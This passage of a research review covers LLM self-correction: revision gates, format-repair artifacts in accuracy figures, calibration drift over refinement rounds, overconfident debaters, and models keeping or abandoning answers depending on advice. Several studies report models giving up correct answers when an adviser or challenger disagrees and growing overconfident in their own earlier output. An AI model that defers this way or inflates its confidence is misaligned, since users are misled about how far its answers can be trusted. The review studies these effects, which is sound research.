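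Zhang measured the probability that one model in this comparison, Qwen2.5-7B, assigned to the correct answer before and after the review. The review lowered that probability on a substantial share of the questions. This is evidence that reconsidering can move a model's belief away from the correct answer, but it does not measure calibration, which would require comparing the model's confidence in its chosen answer with its accuracy.

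### Deciding from the first answer whether to revise

Revision may help on some questions and hurt on others, so Zhang trained small classifiers, called gates, to decide when to run a review. A gate uses only information from the first response, including token-probability confidence, the response's length and whether the answer is in the requested format. It is trained on questions with known answers to predict recoveries (wrong answers corrected) and harmful flips (right answers made wrong), and it uses those predictions to either keep the first answer or run the review.

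The gate worked best for Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ. Revising everything lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, whereas the gate raised it to 86.0%. The revisions it let through corrected 276 wrong answers and made 106 correct answers wrong. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the gate scored 43.6%, only 0.6 points more than revising everything, so nearly all of that model's improvement came from the review itself.

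In other settings, the gate prevented gains from revision. Qwen3-Coder-30B scored 56.1% on Corr2Cause with the gate, compared with 83.7% when it revised every answer. Zhang also tested a selector that chose, for each setting, whether to keep the first answers, revise them all or use the gate. The selected policy still scored below the first answers in 10 of the 82 settings.

Zhang tried simple thresholds on one type of information at a time and reported the median gain over the first answers. Confidence thresholds gained 0.4 points on BoolQ, 0.1 on GSM8K and nothing on Corr2Cause. Answer-format thresholds gained 0.4, 0.6 and 1.1 points on the same tasks. On GSM8K and Corr2Cause, a badly formatted first answer was apparently a better reason to revise than low confidence, though the ranking is rough because the comparisons cover different sets of models.

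Zhang calls the gate results exploratory. The surviving records do not link every reported figure to the saved gate that produced it, so it remains possible that some gates were tuned on the same questions used to score them. The 86.0% result for Qwen2.5-7B is promising but needs to be repeated with separate questions for tuning and scoring.

### Corrections that only repair the format

The usefulness of format information points to a problem with the accuracy figures. Marking software usually counts an unreadable response as wrong, so a review that only makes the answer readable looks like a recovery.

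Chen and colleagues separate such repairs from real changes of answer by sorting questions according to which of the two responses the software could read. The change in accuracy is then

accuracy change = content change + format recovery − format loss.

Content change is recoveries minus harmful flips among questions where both responses were readable. Format recovery counts unreadable first responses followed by readable, correct ones. Format loss counts correct first answers followed by unreadable responses. Dividing each count by the total number of questions makes the three terms add up exactly.

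On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Qwen3.5-9B appeared to gain 14.5 points from revision, but 13.8 of those points came from format recovery and only 0.7 from content change. Many unreadable responses had run out of tokens before reaching an answer, and in others the model had copied a placeholder from the prompt instead of filling it in. When Chen and colleagues rewrote the prompts and raised the token limits, the measured effect of revision on GSM8K went from −21.3 points to −1.7 for a 2-billion-parameter model and from −6.8 to +1.0 for a 4-billion-parameter model.

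One objection is that a response that becomes readable may also contain a new answer. To check, Chen and colleagues left the reasoning from both stages unchanged, added a short request for the final answer, and restricted the next tokens to valid options or digits. Every response then had a readable answer. Where unreadable first responses had been common, this method closed a median 71% of the gap between the apparent effect and the content change. Qwen3.5-9B's 14.5-point gain on MMLU shrank to 5.3 points. The remainder could be real corrections that the split missed, or forcing an answer could have helped the model. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

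In a related check, researchers added "Therefore, my final answer is" to the 4-billion-parameter model's unreadable mathematics responses. The model then gave the right answer 63.5% of the time, compared with 19.2% after two full rounds of review, which took more computation.

Apart from format effects, the models with 4 billion or more parameters hardly changed their answers on most tasks. Short factual questions were an exception, with the 4-billion-parameter model gaining 3.0 points from changes in content. Gemma-4-12B changed none of its readable answers on three question sets, so those results give no evidence that it can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters changed between 7% and 20% of their answers in five of six settings and lost accuracy in all five.

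It is unclear how much this affects Zhang's figures, but the GSM8K scores look suspicious. Qwen2.5-7B started at 21.7%, whereas Liu and colleagues measured 83.6% for a model of the same name on the same problems. A gap that large probably comes from the test procedure. Records from one of Zhang's runs, with Olmo-3-7B, show a limit of 256 tokens per response, which is short for a worked solution. Only 18 of its 1,319 first responses were unreadable, yet only 40% were right. Software that accepts a number from an unfinished calculation would produce this pattern, and the format split would miss the problem because it would count those responses as readable. Llama-3.1-8B's large gain may likewise come partly from problems that it finished only on the second attempt.

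The same run shows that software can make a model look entrenched. Olmo-3-7B had 533 right answers both before and after the review, and no answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In 869 cases the model explicitly chose to keep its answer. In another 432, the first answer stayed by default because the software changed an answer only when it received a valid instruction to do so.

Chen and colleagues also repeated an older method that tells the model to keep its answer if it is confident and update it otherwise. If the two answers differ, a further prompt asks the model to choose between them. The original study reported a rise from 74.9% to 78.5% for GPT-3.5. Qwen3.5-9B fell from 89.5% to 85.5%, then rose to 88.2%. Formatting again caused part of the problem, because the method marks final answers with symbols that Qwen also uses for headings. Among readable answers, changes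 in content produced a net gain of half a point. OpenAI has retired the original GPT-3.5 version, so nobody can check whether the first result was also a format effect.

### Multiple choice and free answers

The form of the question also affects whether a model changes its answer. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) used two question sets, each with multiple-choice and open-ended versions. One set is about what ambiguous pronouns refer to, and the other is about common misconceptions. Six models, from SmolLM2-1.7B to Gemini 2.0 Flash, reviewed their earlier responses for up to five rounds.

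With fixed options, the models rarely changed their answers, so they kept their right answers but also most of their wrong ones. With free-form answers, they changed far more often. The first round or two corrected many errors, but in later rounds changes from right to wrong became more common, and accuracy levelled off or fell. Rahmani and colleagues attribute the later damage to drift, in which successive rewrites move the answer away from the question.

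The grading also differed between the two formats. A program checked whether the chosen option was correct, while language models judged the free answers. A judge can give different verdicts on two wordings of the same answer, so some of the extra flips may come from the grading. Multiple choice does not guarantee stability either. GPT-3.5 lost half its accuracy on five-option questions in the 2023 test, though with a prompt that pressed it to find faults. Rahmani and colleagues only asked the models to review their previous responses and answer.

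*Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* (Zhan, Cui and Zhang, 2026) found similar stability on medical multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o could review its work up to ten times, stopping when it approved the answer. Its accuracy rose from 87.8% to 88.8% on US licensing questions and fell from 70.8% to 69.0% on questions about research abstracts. On each set, it accepted more than 85% of its first answers without revision. Only 70.8% of its first answers about abstracts were right, so it must have approved at least about half of the wrong ones.

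### Newer models

Most of these models are small or old. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models closer to the frontier, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They found large gains on SAT, a logic task in which the model must assign true or false to each variable so that a formula is true. Finding such an assignment can be hard, but checking one only requires substituting the values. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6% without changing any right answers to wrong ones, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview rose from 97% to 100%.

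Results were much weaker on a set of hard multiple-choice reasoning questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from wrong to right on 12.75% of all the questions and from right to wrong on 13.25%, so its accuracy fell from 35.0% to 34.5%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview corrected 4.0% and spoiled 2.9%, which raised its accuracy about one point from 84%. Part of the contrast with SAT may come from the procedure, because the reasoning questions had a separate critique step and SAT did not. But even among the reasoning tasks, which shared one procedure, average gains were larger on tasks whose answers two other language models rated as easier to check.

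When an answer is easy to check, the model can find its error without outside help. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that judging correctness is the weak point. The 29-model study leaves two other explanations open, because it did not compare revision with fresh attempts and its transition counts do not separate real corrections from repaired formats.

Stronger models may not be better at correcting their own mistakes. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites work by Li in which weaker models corrected a larger share of their errors than stronger ones, whose errors were deeper. Figures from Stav and colleagues only partly fit this pattern. The Gemini model corrected about 9% of its wrong answers on open-ended reasoning questions, the lowest share of the five models, but 25% on multiple-choice questions, the second highest.

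Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, applied older review methods to two models that write long reasoning traces, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. One task was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Proposed solutions are easy to check, but one round of critique and rewriting lowered DeepSeek-R1's score from 84.7% to 52.0%, and a checklist method lowered o3-mini's from 86.7% to zero. Bad reasoning is unlikely to have spoiled every solution from a model that can solve most of these puzzles, so a format failure seems more likely. If so, the other losses on this task may also be partly format failures.

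Wan and colleagues propose having the model restate the task as a general template that lists its variables and constraints, then solve it again with that template. The review therefore starts from the problem rather than from the flaws in the old answer. Over five tasks, this raised o3-mini's average from 73% to 78% and GPT-4o-mini's from 30% to 54%. But the template also gives the model extra guidance, so a fair comparison would require giving the model the same template before its first attempt.

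### Training models to correct themselves

These experiments all used models as released, but developers can also train a model to revise. In SCoRe, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model answers a question, sees its answer and writes a second one, and reinforcement learning rewards it for good results. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) describes two problems that Kumar and colleagues identified in training for correction. Example corrections may not match the model's current mistakes, and the model may learn to make only minimal edits, in which case training would entrench its first answers. SCoRe addresses the mismatch by training on the model's own attempts. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) lists later methods that also train the model to verify its work, either between solutions or while writing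 one.

Training of this kind can improve a model's answers without teaching it when to keep them. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) replied to a model's answer with a competing answer and an argument for it. Qwen3-8B ended on the right answer only 53.3% of the time when it was right and the challenger was wrong, compared with 84.1% when the challenger was right and it was wrong. For Gemma-2 9B the figures were 25.1% and 93.2%, so it usually gave in whether or not the challenger was right. Versions trained with SCoRe gave better first answers but abandoned right ones about as often as versions without that training.

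In the format experiments, models of similar size did nearly the opposite, leaving almost every readable answer unchanged. The models are not the same, but the contrast fits the earlier prompt comparisons. Whether a model changes its answer seems to depend heavily on how strongly the text it is given suggests an error, and much less on whether the answer is wrong.

Abbasloo and Cheng's own method trains the model on that distinction. The model answers a question and then, in a separate context, argues against its answer whether or not it is right. Back in its first role, it judges whether the opposing answer is correct and gives a final answer. The training rewards correct answers and correct judgments. It equally penalizes giving up a right answer and staying wrong after a correct challenge, so the model isn't rewarded simply for keeping its answer or changing it.

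When eleven frontier models challenged their answers, the trained Qwen model gave up right answers 25 percentage points less often than the conventionally trained versions, and the trained Gemma model did so 36 points less often. The training did not make their first answers worse. Abbasloo and Cheng score every result by the accuracy of the final answer, so the experiment does not show whether a model that has learned when to hold its position also reports confidence that matches its accuracy.

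## Repeating self-refinement for several rounds

Developers often have a model review its answer several times, because it might catch a mistake in the third round that it missed in the first. In each extra round, the model could also change a correct answer to a wrong one or become more confident in a mistake.

The worry that repetition entrenches answers goes back to *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang et al., 2023), which named the problem "degeneration of thought," meaning that once a model is confident in an answer, reflecting on it produces no new ideas, even if the answer is wrong. To measure this, Liang and colleagues made models reflect for five rounds before giving a final answer. They compared each round with the previous one by hand, scoring disagreement as 1 and agreement as 0, and averaged the scores. Disagreement stayed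 low during self-reflection and was higher when two models debated, but the debate prompt told one side to disagree, which created part of that difference.

One trick question asks how many times a small circle turns as it rolls once around a circle with three times its radius. The correct answer is 4, though 3 is tempting. The model's review found no error in its formula or arithmetic, and its answer stayed at 3. On 200 trick questions like this, GPT-3.5 scored 26.0% with a direct answer and 27.5% with self-reflection, a difference of three questions.

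Liang and colleagues inferred confidence from unchanged answers rather than measuring it, and they did not check how often fresh attempts would have given the same wrong answer. A vote among several fresh attempts scored only 29.5%, so many of them were probably misled in the same way. If so, the model may have kept its answers because the questions were misleading, not because it had seen its earlier work.

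### Rising calibration error on exam questions

*Beyond Accuracy* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured confidence over repeated rounds of self-refinement. The study tested Llama-2-7B-chat and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which writes long reasoning traces, on all 57 subjects of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. In each round, the model critiqued and rewrote its current answer. The researchers derived confidence from token probabilities and computed expected calibration error (ECE) with ten bins.

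Researchers who tested repeated self-refinement on Llama-2 and a DeepSeek model concluded that expected calibration error (ECE) rises over successive rounds. With the basic prompt, Llama-2's accuracy generally fell and its calibration got worse. The DeepSeek model's accuracy dipped and then climbed, while its ECE stayed high throughout. In both models, high-confidence answers were less accurate in round five than in round one.

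ECE can rise without a model becoming more confident. If confidence stays at 0.90 while accuracy falls from 50% to 40%, ECE rises from 0.40 to 0.50. This could explain much of Llama-2's result. Lost accuracy is a weaker explanation for the DeepSeek model, whose high-confidence answers got worse although its overall accuracy improved. The reviews may have moved some wrong answers into the top confidence bins, but this is a guess because the study did not track individual answers.

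The calibration errors are also suspiciously large. Llama-2's ECE stayed below 0.7, and the DeepSeek model's was higher. If overconfidence causes an ECE of 0.7, accuracy can be at most 30%, and random guessing among four options gives 25%. Either the models were close to guessing or the software misread some of their answers.

In some runs, the model first wrote out its reasoning in up to 128 or 512 tokens, and the harness kept that text in the prompt for every later round. This tended to lower ECE, especially for Llama-2, and the 512-token limit gave both models their best accuracy in the plain refinement runs. Keeping the text also carried any mistake in the reasoning into every review. With the 512-token limit, Llama-2 lost accuracy in late rounds because the prompt outgrew its 4,096-token context window.

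These are two small, old models on one multiple-choice benchmark, and the study has no comparison with fresh attempts.

### When to calibrate

The same researchers asked whether calibration could undo the damage, and when to apply it. They used a form of temperature scaling in which a small network predicts the temperature for each task. They tried calibrating once before the refinement rounds, after every round, and once at the end.

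Huang, Li and colleagues say in their abstract that calibrating after every round is the most effective way to reduce ECE, but in their results and conclusion they favor calibrating once at the end. That gave a markedly lower ECE than calibrating first or after every round. For Llama-2, those other two orders produced a higher ECE than refining without calibration. The results section is probably the better guide because it describes the experiment in detail.

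Calibrating first probably works badly because the correction is fitted to the confidence of the first answers, and later rounds change both the answers and their confidence. The result for calibrating after every round is harder to explain, because that procedure also ends with a calibration. Huang, Li and colleagues suggest that the refinement rounds in between weaken the effect of calibration, but they did not test this.

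Accuracy also varied with the order. Calibrating first gave the DeepSeek model a steady rise, and calibrating after every round gave Llama-2 its best accuracy of the three orders. Temperature scaling alone should not change accuracy, so these differences may come from randomness in how the software sampled the answers. The experiment still gives developers a practical reason to fit the correction to answers from the last round, since those are the ones the agent will deliver.

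### Falling calibration error on bias questions

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, found the opposite pattern in Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model. Its uncertainty and calibration error both fell over successive rounds on two tasks. The tasks were answering BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions that test for social bias, and completing provocative sentences without toxic language.

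For BBQ, the researchers calculated confidence from the probabilities of the answer options. Expected calibration error settled by the first or second round. For the sentences, they measured uncertainty by how much sampled completions varied in meaning, and a rank-based calibration error settled around round six.

The BBQ result depends heavily on the choice of questions. Each one describes two people and asks something about them that the text does not reveal, such as which of them behaved badly. Liu, Mao and colleagues used only these ambiguous questions, so the right answer was always "unknown". A model that shifts towards "unknown" on every question becomes both more accurate and more confident. If it gave that answer to everything with full confidence, its ECE would be zero, even if it could not tell which questions can be answered.

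The first prompt already told the model to avoid bias and stereotypes, but the researchers compared the answers with a baseline that lacked this instruction. Most of the drop in ECE had happened by the first round, so the drop came largely from better instructions rather than revision. The same flaw explained the apparent gain on the writing task in the 2023 self-correction study.

Liu, Mao and colleagues attribute the falling uncertainty to moral concepts that the instructions activate in the model. In the sentence task, they inserted instructions to write toxic text at rounds 2, 5 and 8. An internal measure of toxicity jumped immediately, despite the preceding harmless rounds. The latest instruction evidently affected the model more than its own earlier output did, which is the opposite of entrenchment. They also trained a classifier that used the change in this measure to predict whether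 uncertainty had fallen between two rounds, with 83% accuracy. That accuracy is hard to interpret unless we know how often uncertainty fell, because always guessing "fell" might score nearly as well.

| | Exam questions | Bias questions |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Huang, Li and colleagues | Liu, Mao and colleagues |
| Models | Llama-2-7B-chat, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Zephyr-7B |
| Right answer | Varies by question | Always "unknown" |
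| Review prompt | Write feedback, then a new answer | Keep the answer if very confident that it is unbiased |
| Confidence | Token probabilities | Token probabilities |
| Accuracy with the basic prompt | Fell for Llama-2; dipped, then rose for the DeepSeek model | Rose in round one, then stayed level |
| ECE | Rose or stayed high | Fell by round one or two, then stayed level |

The confidence measures are too similar to explain the opposite results. Accuracy is a more likely explanation, because rising confidence doesn't harm calibration if accuracy rises with it. The instructions may also matter, since the bias prompt specifies the kind of error to avoid and the exam loop does not. Nobody has run the same model on both tasks with matched prompts, so the separate effects of task, instruction and model are untested. One useful test would be to repeat the bias experiment on BBQ questions whose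 text gives the answer, where a habit of answering "unknown" would produce confident mistakes.

### One loop on several kinds of question

Zong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CritiCal*, come closer to a matched comparison because they ran the same loop on several kinds of question. They put four models through five rounds of self-critique on six question sets. In every round, the model received all its earlier responses and reassessed both its answer and its stated confidence.

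Accuracy did not improve notably. On factual questions, average ECE rose and AUROC fell, while on mathematics both scores improved slightly. This fits the idea that a model can check a calculation by rereading it, but not a fact.

Over the rounds, the Llama model's confidence fell and the Qwen model's rose, regardless of subject. Confidence mostly changed less in two models with long reasoning traces. Repeated review therefore does not make every model more confident, and it may mainly amplify a tendency the model already has.

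For Qwen2.5-7B on factual multiple-choice questions, self-critique raised ECE from 0.195 to 0.238. Accuracy fell by 1.3 points, which explains less than a third of that increase. AUROC stayed at 0.63, so self-critique made confidence match accuracy less well overall without changing how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

Zong and colleagues then had GPT-4o critique models' confidence with access to a reference solution, and trained the models on these critiques. On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, the training lowered Qwen2.5-7B's ECE from 0.226 to 0.179, whereas self-critique had raised it to 0.238. Unlike the model prompted to critique itself, the trained model had learned from information about which answers were right.

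Evidence on newer models is limited. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, Harshavardhan (2026) held five-turn conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using neutral follow-ups such as a request for more detail. Claude's average confidence fell by 3.2 points, with almost all of the drop on open-ended questions, and the other two models showed no significant change. None of the follow-ups requested a correction, and each model answered only 15 questions.

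The calibration scores from that study look unreliable. When Harshavardhan asked Gemini the same questions again in fresh conversations, its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.327 to 0.005. Gemini could not have learned from the earlier conversations, so a scoring error is the more likely explanation.

### Where accuracy settles

The recovery rate *r* and the harm rate *h* show how the same rise in confidence can be justified on one task and not on another. If *a*ₜ is accuracy after round *t*, then

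*a*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *h*) × *a*ₜ + *r* × (1 − *a*ₜ).

With the rates from the earlier worked example, *r* = 0.20 and *h* = 0.05, accuracy goes from 60% to 65% and then to 68.75%. Each round closes a quarter of the remaining distance to the 80% limit. If the rates stay constant, accuracy after *t* rounds is

*a*ₜ = *L* − (1 − *r* − *h*)ᵗ × (*L* − *a*₀), where *L* = *r* / (*r* + *h*).

If confidence climbs to 1 over the same rounds, the model ends up 20 percentage points overconfident, even though every round made it more accurate. In general, the final overconfidence is 1 − *L*, or *h* / (*r* + *h*), which depends only on the ratio of the two rates.

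The table applies the formula to three invented pairs of rates, all starting from 60%.

| Recovery rate *r* | Harm rate *h* | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 5 | Limit | Excess if confidence reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 65.0% | 68.8% | 75.3% | 80.0% | 20 points |
| 0.60 | 0.01 | 83.4% | 92.5% | 98.0% | 98.4% | 1.6 points |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 55.0% | 51.3% | 44.7% | 40.0% | 60 points |

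Accuracy on the bias questions rose quickly and then held, similar to the second row. Llama-2's accuracy on the exam questions kept falling, similar to the third row. A model that became equally sure in both settings would be well calibrated on the bias questions and badly overconfident on the exam questions. This could reconcile the two studies, though neither reports the rates needed to confirm it.

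In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, researchers at Peking University and Alibaba tested the formula on real models. They estimated the starting accuracy and both rates from a single round, used them to predict the accuracy curve, and compared it with the results of five actual rounds. The tests covered eight models and eight datasets, but not all 64 combinations. The predicted curves were close to the actual ones when plotted, and for Llama 3 8B the two rates stayed nearly constant from round to round.

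The formula also fits the results for Llama 3 8B on school mathematics, where the review prompt "Are you sure?" made accuracy fall round by round towards a limit below its starting point. If an outside checker prevents right answers from being changed, *h* is zero, and accuracy approaches 100% for any recovery rate above zero.

Constant rates were more likely in these tests because the harness passed on only the latest answer, so a review in round five looked much like one in round one. In a loop that keeps the whole history, the prompt also contains the model's earlier answers. If the model's thinking then degenerates as Liang and colleagues described, both rates should fall in later rounds, and accuracy would stop changing before it reached the limit. Their reflection loop included earlier rounds, so their finding does not contradict the constant rates.

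The assumption of fixed rates can also fail when some wrong answers are easier to correct than others. Suppose a model has 40 wrong answers, and each round has a 40% chance of correcting each of 20 of them and no chance of correcting the other 20. The first round corrects 8 answers, a recovery rate of 20%. If no right answers become wrong, the second round corrects about 5 of the remaining 32, a rate of 15%. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026), which applies the same formula to teams of agents, accordingly treats the limit as an extrapolation that holds only if the rates stay fixed.

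Answers can keep changing after accuracy levels off. At the 80% limit in the first row, each further round would make 4 of every 80 right answers wrong and correct 4 of every 20 wrong ones. Entrenched answers would also keep accuracy stable, so researchers have to track individual answers to tell the two apart.

### Growing surer of wrong answers

In *SGIC*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) tracked individual answers and the model's uncertainty about them. Their system gives a model ten documents and a question from HotpotQA. In each later round, the prompt also contains the model's earlier answers, each with an uncertainty score computed from token probabilities. After up to five rounds, the system keeps the answer with the lowest uncertainty.

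Llama-2-7B trained for this loop scored 77.2%, compared with 69.1% after ordinary training on the same task. When the prompt included the earlier answer but no uncertainty scores, the score was 71.8%. Including the uncertainty scores seems to have helped more than including the earlier answer.

The loop failed to reach a right answer on 1,080 of 7,405 questions. In 693 of these, the model kept a wrong answer while its uncertainty fell. The documents stayed the same from round to round, so this is fairly direct entrenchment. In the other 387, uncertainty was still rising when the five rounds ended. Choosing the least uncertain answer makes the first group worse, because it favors the mistakes the model has become sure of. This reading relies on the researchers' description of their results, because the printed formula makes an answer's score rise with its token probabilities and so would measure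 the opposite of uncertainty.

### Debaters who both expect to win

A debate can reveal overconfidence even when the right answer is unknown, because two opponents cannot both be likely to win. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 three-round debates on six policy motions among ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. After each of its speeches, a model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning.

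If the models were well calibrated, their bets would average 50 across the two sides. They averaged 72.9 after the opening speeches, 77.7 after the rebuttals and 83.3 after the closing speeches. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended with bets of at least 75. The models' average overconfidence grew from about 23 points to 33, even though they had read more opposing arguments.

The models' opening bets might have been higher partly because they believed the opponent was a weaker model. To rule this out, Prasad and Nguyen had models debate copies of themselves and told them that the opponent was equally capable. The average bet still rose from 64.1 to 75.2. When the prompt also stated that the chance of winning was exactly 50%, the average bet rose from 50.0 to 57.1. No debate in that condition ended with both sides above 75, so stating the odds prevented the most extreme contradictions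 but not the rise.

The debates differ from self-refinement in ways that could inflate confidence. Each model had to defend an assigned side, and it bet on whether it would win rather than whether an answer was correct. It also placed each bet after writing its own speech but before reading the opponent's speech for that round, so it had always seen one more speech for its side than against it. The experiment does not separate the effect of this imbalance from that of the model rereading its own text. It also cannot establish which side's confidence was mistaken in a given debate, because the AI judges disagreed with each other and sometimes with their own earlier verdicts.

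Confidence rose less when Prasad and Nguyen told models to think through both why they would win and why the opponent could win. The average bet rose from 67.0 to 70.1, or about 3 points, compared with 10 or 11 in most of the other conditions. The models were still about 17 points too confident at the start, so the instruction slowed the growth of overconfidence more than it corrected the first estimate.

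## Showing a model its own earlier answer

Prasad and Nguyen could not separate the effect of rereading one's own text from the pressure to defend a side in their debates. In a July 2025 preprint, Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind and University College London described a simpler experiment, in which they asked a model the same question twice, the second time with its first answer either visible or hidden. This would not work on people, who remember the choice they have just made, but researchers can record a model's first answer and its confidence, then leave both out of the second prompt.

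### The two-turn design

Each question named a city and gave two possible latitudes. For Ban Pa Sak, the options were 16.8 and 25.3. The wrong option was off by half the true latitude, which made the questions hard enough that Gemma 3 12B got about 76% right. Gemma replied with a letter in a fixed format and showed no working.

The second prompt repeated the question and either showed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx". It also described an adviser, presented as another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The researchers invented this adviser and chose its answer, which matched Gemma's, differed from it, or was also replaced with "xx". The prompt then told Gemma that it could change its original answer and asked for a final one.

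Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each of 36 conditions, which combined two displays, three kinds of advice and six stated accuracies. The researchers calculated confidence from the token probabilities of the two options, using temperature scaling that gave an ECE of 0.09 on separate questions. They tracked confidence in the option Gemma chose first, even if it later switched, so the figures before and after refer to the same answer.

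### The effect of seeing the answer

Averaged across all three kinds of advice, Gemma changed 32.5% of its answers when they were hidden and 13.1% when they were visible. These averages understate the contrast. When Gemma could see its answer, it changed it only when the adviser disagreed. When the answer was hidden and there was no advice, Gemma changed roughly 12% of its answers, as calculated from the reported averages. That is about how often a repeated question gets a different answer because of random sampling and small differences in the prompt.

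When its first answer was hidden and it received no advice, Gemma mostly changed answers that had low initial confidence. When the first answer was visible, it kept even its least confident ones. This is a bad sign for loops that use low confidence to trigger a review, because the model may keep the answers that the review is meant to reconsider.

Showing the model its earlier answer also raised confidence by about 0.21. Kumaran and colleagues call the whole pattern a choice-supportive bias, a psychology term for favoring an option because one has already chosen it.

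They tested whether the rise was justified by comparing Gemma's final confidence with that of an ideal Bayesian reasoner, which starts from Gemma's first confidence and changes it only as far as the evidence justifies. Without advice there is no new evidence, so the ideal confidence doesn't change. Gemma's final confidence was 0.210 above the ideal when the answer was visible and 0.001 above it when the answer was hidden. The 0.001 is a signed average, so rises and falls can cancel out, but it shows that asking again did not by itself inflate confidence on average.

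This comparison is with Gemma's first confidence, not the true latitudes. However, no answer changed in the visible condition without advice, so accuracy did not change either. If the ECE of 0.09 also held for the test questions, average first confidence was within 0.09 of accuracy, and a rise of 0.21 would leave Gemma at least 0.12 overconfident.

### How far contrary advice should move confidence

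Advice is evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its weight. Suppose Gemma has 80% confidence in option b, and an adviser with 70% accuracy chooses a. If b is right, the adviser has made a mistake, which happens 30% of the time. If a is right, the adviser is correct, which happens 70% of the time. So

*P*(b is right, given the advice) = (0.80 × 0.30) / (0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70) = 0.24 / 0.38 = 0.63.

Confidence should fall by 17 points, which leaves b as the better choice. But when Gemma's answer was hidden, contrary advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, on average. At that ratio, confidence in this example would fall by 43 points to 37%, and Gemma would switch to a. Advice that agreed with Gemma's answer moved its confidence about 1.1 times as far as it should have.

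The 2.58 is a rough figure. It averages a ratio over individual trials, and the ratio becomes very large when the ideal change is close to zero. For an adviser with 50% accuracy the ideal change is exactly zero, so the ratio has no value at all. The points at which Gemma switched are easier to interpret. On a two-option question, an ideal reasoner switches only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. Kumaran and colleagues estimated Gemma's switching points with the first answer hidden:

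| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal reasoner switches below | Gemma switched half the time at |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% confidence | 77% confidence |
| 60% | 60% confidence | 92% confidence |
| 70% | 70% confidence | 96% confidence |

An adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-option question is no better than a coin toss, yet its advice led Gemma to change most of the answers in which it had less than 77% confidence.

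Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may make models too deferential. They note that a model that was simply deferring would also give too much weight to agreement, and Gemma did not. The prompt may also have contributed, because a reminder that the model can change its answer, placed next to a different answer, may read as a hint that the first one was wrong.

When Gemma could see its earlier answer and the adviser disagreed, the two biases pushed in opposite directions. Gemma ended up 0.086 above the ideal, compared with 0.300 below it when the answer was hidden. The visible condition looks better calibrated only because one bias offset most of the other.

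### Testing three explanations

Gemma might have been copying the visible letter without rereading the question. To check, the researchers asked it which of two two-digit numbers was even, a task it always got right, and replaced its answer in the second prompt with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted wrong answer 74.5% of the time and its own right answer 8.8% of the time, so it was not copying blindly. The test is weaker evidence about the latitude questions, where Gemma often did not know the answer and rereading would have helped it less.

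The researchers also tested whether the effect occurs simply because text in the prompt outweighs knowledge stored in the model's parameters. They invented cities and put 400 of them in the prompt with their latitudes, so that the first answer and the facts were both in the context. Gemma still changed fewer answers when it could see its first answer, 17.2% compared with 33.2%. The preprint's main text reports no significant difference in size between this effect and the original one, but a caption describes this effect as significantly smaller.

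In the third test, the prompt attributed the first answer to another language model of similar size and unknown accuracy. Gemma changed 33.2% of these answers when they were visible and 31.3% when they were hidden, so the bias disappeared. A reasoner that weighs evidence would give more weight to another model's answer, which is at least a second opinion, than to its own earlier answer, which adds nothing its first confidence did not already reflect.

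The results of the authorship test showed only how often answers changed. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured confidence directly. The researchers put the same answer either in the model's turn of a conversation or in the user's message, then asked the model how likely that answer was to be correct. On multiple-choice exam questions, six open-weight models gave higher confidence to answers in their own turn. The average difference was 0.16 when the researchers measured confidence by the probability of the reply "true", 0.18 when the models stated a percentage, and 0.27 when they chose a label such as "high". GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with differences of 0.08, 0.11 and 0.22 on the same three measures.

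Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend moving a model's answer into the user's message before asking for confidence, which lowered ECE in nearly every case. But their main test is biased toward this remedy because it had the models rate all four options of each question. Three-quarters of the rated answers were therefore wrong, and almost anything that lowered confidence would have helped. The gap also appeared on school mathematics and open-ended questions, so it is not limited to that format. The study does not report AUROC, so it is unclear whether moving the answer makes confidence more informative or just lowers it for every answer.

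### Other models

The two biases also appeared in Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o, but their relative strengths differed. The first four rows give final confidence minus ideal confidence, so positive numbers mean overconfidence.

| | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice, answer hidden | 0.001 | −0.079 | −0.154 |
| No advice, answer visible | 0.210 | 0.144 | 0.136 |
| Contrary advice, answer hidden | −0.300 | −0.338 | −0.312 |
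| Contrary advice, answer visible | 0.086 | 0.007 | −0.250 |
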